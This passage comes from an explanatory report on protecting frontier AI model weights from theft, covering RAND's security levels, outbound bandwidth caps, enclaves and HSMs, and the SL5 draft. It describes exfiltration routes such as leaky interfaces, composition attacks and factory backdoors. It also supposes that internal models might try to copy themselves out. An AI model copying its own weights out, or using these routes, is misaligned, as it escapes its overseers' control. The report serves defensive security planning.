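Several rows of the table have no "Yes" in them, so the owner needs other controls. One of the most useful is a limit on how much data can leave the machines that hold the weights. RAND gives the example of a research server that can send out only 400 KB an hour. At that rate, copying 1 TB would take

$$\frac{10^{12}}{400{,}000 \times 24 \times 365} \approx 285 \text{ years}$$

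RAND warns against relying on the full file size, because a model often still works well when each weight is cut to four bits. This reduction would halve the time for this model. A thief might also find part of a mixture-of-experts model useful.

For stronger attackers, RAND wants hardware to enforce the limit, for example through low-bandwidth cables. It suggests keeping total output below about 5% of the size of the weights per year, which would be hard for a popular public service to meet. For a 1 TB model, the allowance is 50 GB a year, which at two bytes per token is 25 billion tokens, or about 790 a second. A single B300 produced over 4,000 tokens a second in Yin and Wang's tests, though with a much smaller model. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to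 legitimate use. Based on these figures, the answer seems to depend on whether the machines serve a few hundred researchers or the public.

An outbound limit also does not stop a thief from sending out a 32-byte key. The owner should therefore limit outbound traffic from the storage that holds the encrypted weights as well, because a thief with the key still needs a copy of those weights to decrypt.

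Anthropic has introduced preliminary limits on outbound bandwidth, according to its May 2025 report *Activating ASL3 protections*. They are among more than 100 security controls aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. Other controls include two-person authorisation for access to weights and a list of the only programs that may run on company devices. The underlying policy excludes "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders", as quoted in a critical LessWrong post, *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*.

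### People, buildings and the public interface

RAND suggests letting at most 100 people run their own code on the weights through an interface with limited output, at most 50 access the weights directly on an isolated network, and at most 20 make copies. If each person has a 2% chance of leaking the weights, as in Nevo's example, cutting a group from 50 people to 20 raises the chance that nobody leaks from 36% to 67%. Some of RAND's experts said weights couldn't be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens. Others considered this unnecessary or unworkable.

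A researcher who only fine-tunes a model can work through a narrower interface that accepts training signals and returns results. This interface needs careful design, because a function that looks harmless can leak all the weights if someone runs it repeatedly. RAND's example is code that returns a single weight by its position.

Two-person approval guards against an insider who is authorized to approve keys or code. RAND recommends that at least two people approve every change to sensitive code, with no way to bypass this rule. At its higher security levels, it adds a delay of at least 24 hours so that an attacker who has taken over two employees' computers can't propose and approve a change overnight. The same rule should apply to changes to an enclave's release policy.

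Guards and locked rooms help protect against the probes that enclaves can't withstand. RAND recommends searching for unauthorised devices every month and, at the top level, never letting anyone work on the system alone. These measures would make it difficult to fit a probe to one of the owner's servers. They wouldn't stop a thief who forges reports with a key from another machine, so the release policy should still list the owner's processors.

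Preventing someone from copying a model through its public interface requires different controls, because the interface is meant to send answers to users. A developer can limit how many requests each account makes, look for patterns that suggest someone is collecting training data, and slightly alter the outputs. RAND considers such AI-specific defences less reliable than most of its other recommendations because the field is new.

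None of the four combinations protects the research behind a model, either. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out that a few lines of code or a brief conversation can give away an important idea.

### RAND's five levels

RAND's 2024 study groups these controls into five security levels, each defined by the attackers it should stop. Each level includes all the controls from the levels below it.

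| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds for weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access control, and encryption on a best-effort basis |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights only on servers; all keys in a key management system |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Interfaces that resist copying; two-person approval |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Confidential computing (enclaves) when available; hardware limits on output |
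| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, or HSM-like devices that run the model |

RAND also asks for independent layers of defence, starting with two at SL3 and rising to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Each layer should hold even if all the others fail.

The study's lists of measures don't name ordinary HSMs. The closest item is the key management system at SL2, which an owner can build on HSMs. By that standard, putting keys in an HSM is a basic precaution that RAND expects long before enclaves.

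Enclaves first appear at SL4, where they must resist physical attack. The key that encrypts the weights must be created inside the enclave and never leave it, and the enclave must run only audited, signed code that outputs nothing except the model's answers.

Attested key release from an HSM doesn't meet every requirement in this part of SL4, because chip makers still exclude attacks like TEE.fail from their threat models and the HSM keeps the wrapping key outside the enclave. A system that uses it is much more secure than most, though.

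The HSM-like device at SL5 would hold the weights, not just the keys, and its hardware would allow only fine-tuning and inference. RAND expects every production copy of a model at this level to run in such a device, but knew of no existing implementation. The specification calls for an enclosure that meets "Security Level 6" of FIPS 140-3, but that standard has only four levels. RAND notes that the device wouldn't prevent abuse of the permitted interfaces.

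RAND's experts disagreed more about the higher security levels than the lower ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. But they overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the strategic next step, even though it wasn't ready for production in mid-2024.

### Later work on the highest level

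In May 2025, Thiergart estimated informally that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. The task force she co-leads has since drafted requirements for SL5, concentrating on those that take years to prepare. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 expert staff, several years and a budget of up to $1 billion. They want developers to have the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

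The design places "Weight Enclaves" inside a network that has no outside connections. Despite the name, these are groups of machines in a single building, not protected areas of a processor. Hardware limits how much data can leave each enclave. Only tested and signed code runs there, and nobody can write code interactively. Data too large for the outbound limit has to travel on encrypted physical media. This could rule out training one model across several sites, unless developers find a way to train with, say, one exchange of updates a day by courier.

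Thiergart and colleagues also want more from the chips than current GPU enclaves provide. They note that on Blackwell, memory isolation and code checks depend on the CPU's enclave. They want the accelerator to control access to its own memory and to decrypt data itself, without trusting the host. They also want tamper protection wherever data is in plaintext, including the compute cores and memory, and suggest that the accelerator might erase the data when it detects an attack. Such a GPU would be built like an HSM and would be quite close to the device that RAND imagined.

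Signed code is also vulnerable to a composition attack. A malicious host could run individually permitted operations in an order that copies out the weights, much as repeated reads of single weights would. One remedy is firmware that accepts only approved sequences of operations. Another is to combine the operations into larger programs that experts have checked as a whole.

The draft lists fewer defenses against a dishonest chip maker. It recommends that developers test a sample of accelerators before accepting them and that makers guard against tampering during design and manufacture. According to the draft, someone who can modify a chip at the factory can install a backdoor that bypasses all the other defenses.

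The network can't serve the public because it has no outside connections. Thiergart and colleagues mainly intend it for a developer whose models do much of its AI research internally. They also treat those models as possible insiders that might try to copy themselves out, which the outbound limits would hinder. A public chatbot would have to run at a lower security level, where an enclave is one of the few protections against whoever controls the host.

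### What developers and governments have asked for

OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (3 May 2024) called for six security measures, starting with trusted computing for AI accelerators. OpenAI wanted GPUs that can prove they are genuine, and weights that stay encrypted until they are loaded onto the GPU. It also wanted owners to be able to encrypt weights for specific GPUs, so that only hardware belonging to authorised parties could decrypt them.

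OpenAI called GPU enclaves "nascent", noted that CPU versions had had several vulnerabilities, and said that success was "far from given", which it took as a reason to start investing. It was also sceptical of "airgap" as a slogan, because users have to reach the model, and preferred flexible isolation that lets the most sensitive systems work offline. It also proposed two-person rules, defence in depth, and research into switches that could isolate a data centre or wipe its data remotely.

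The UK government's *Secure AI infrastructure* (January 2026), a request for information that committed nobody to buying anything, invited companies and researchers to describe threats to AI systems and ways to counter them. A research programme run by the science ministry, the AI Security Institute and the National Cyber Security Centre will use the answers to choose technical pilots. The eight possible research areas include confidential computing that resists side channels, controls against unauthorised copying of weights, and monitoring of the fast links between accelerators. The government also asked who would buy stronger security and what could be added to existing data centres.

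The Confidential Computing Consortium (2026), an industry body whose members include companies that make or sell enclave technology, replied the following month. It recommended making confidential computing central to the defence, with keys held in HSMs and released only after attestation, as in the last column of the table. It argued that ordinary cloud security leaves weights accessible to the provider's administrators, and that contracts and certificates cannot replace cryptographic proof. It also called for attestation reports that work across AMD, Intel, Arm and NVIDIA hardware.

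The consortium conceded that nobody can fully prevent extraction through a public interface, and said enclaves need to be combined with rate limits and monitoring. But its reply didn't mention TEE.fail, which researchers had disclosed four months earlier, or that the makers treat such attacks as out of scope. That is a serious omission for a government deciding how far to rely on enclaves.

### Enclaves now, or simpler controls first?

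The main reason to adopt enclaves now is to protect weights from the host administrator. For a developer that rents its servers, HSMs, approval rules and background checks on its own staff do little to stop an intruder who controls the provider's host. A limit on outbound data would slow the intruder, but the provider may be the one enforcing it. The technology has also matured since RAND's experts called it unready. Enclaves can now cover eight or more GPUs, and they slow a well-tuned server by only a few percent.

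Enclaves can also protect customers' prompts, which can offset part of their cost. A LessWrong post, *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, gives about a 70% chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch services offering this protection by mid-2027. The same protections would then guard both the weights and customers' data, and the developer would have a commercial reason to maintain them.

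However, there is a good case for spending on simpler controls first. RAND generally advises organisations to complete one level before investing heavily in the next, because costs rise steeply and strength in one area doesn't make up for a gap in another. An enclave does little good if an employee can copy the weights from a research server. Outbound limits and two-person approval also work on any chip, whereas many accelerators have no confidential mode. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes exploring a small, secure program to load and run models for this reason. Every enclave also needs engineers to maintain its measurements and policies, which leaves them less time to close off easier routes to the weights.

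A developer that owns its data centres and employs the people who run them should probably start with the simpler controls. Its own administrators are still a risk, but it can supervise them directly. A developer that rents servers for its most valuable models has a stronger reason to adopt enclaves early. It should set up attested release from the start, because an enclave that takes its key from a software store adds cost but little protection.

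Both kinds of developer have reason to start some of the work before they need the result. RAND exempts measures with long lead times from its advice, and Thiergart and colleagues warn that hardware security features take years to develop. A developer that waits until it needs a tamper-resistant accelerator will have to use whatever chip makers have designed without its input.
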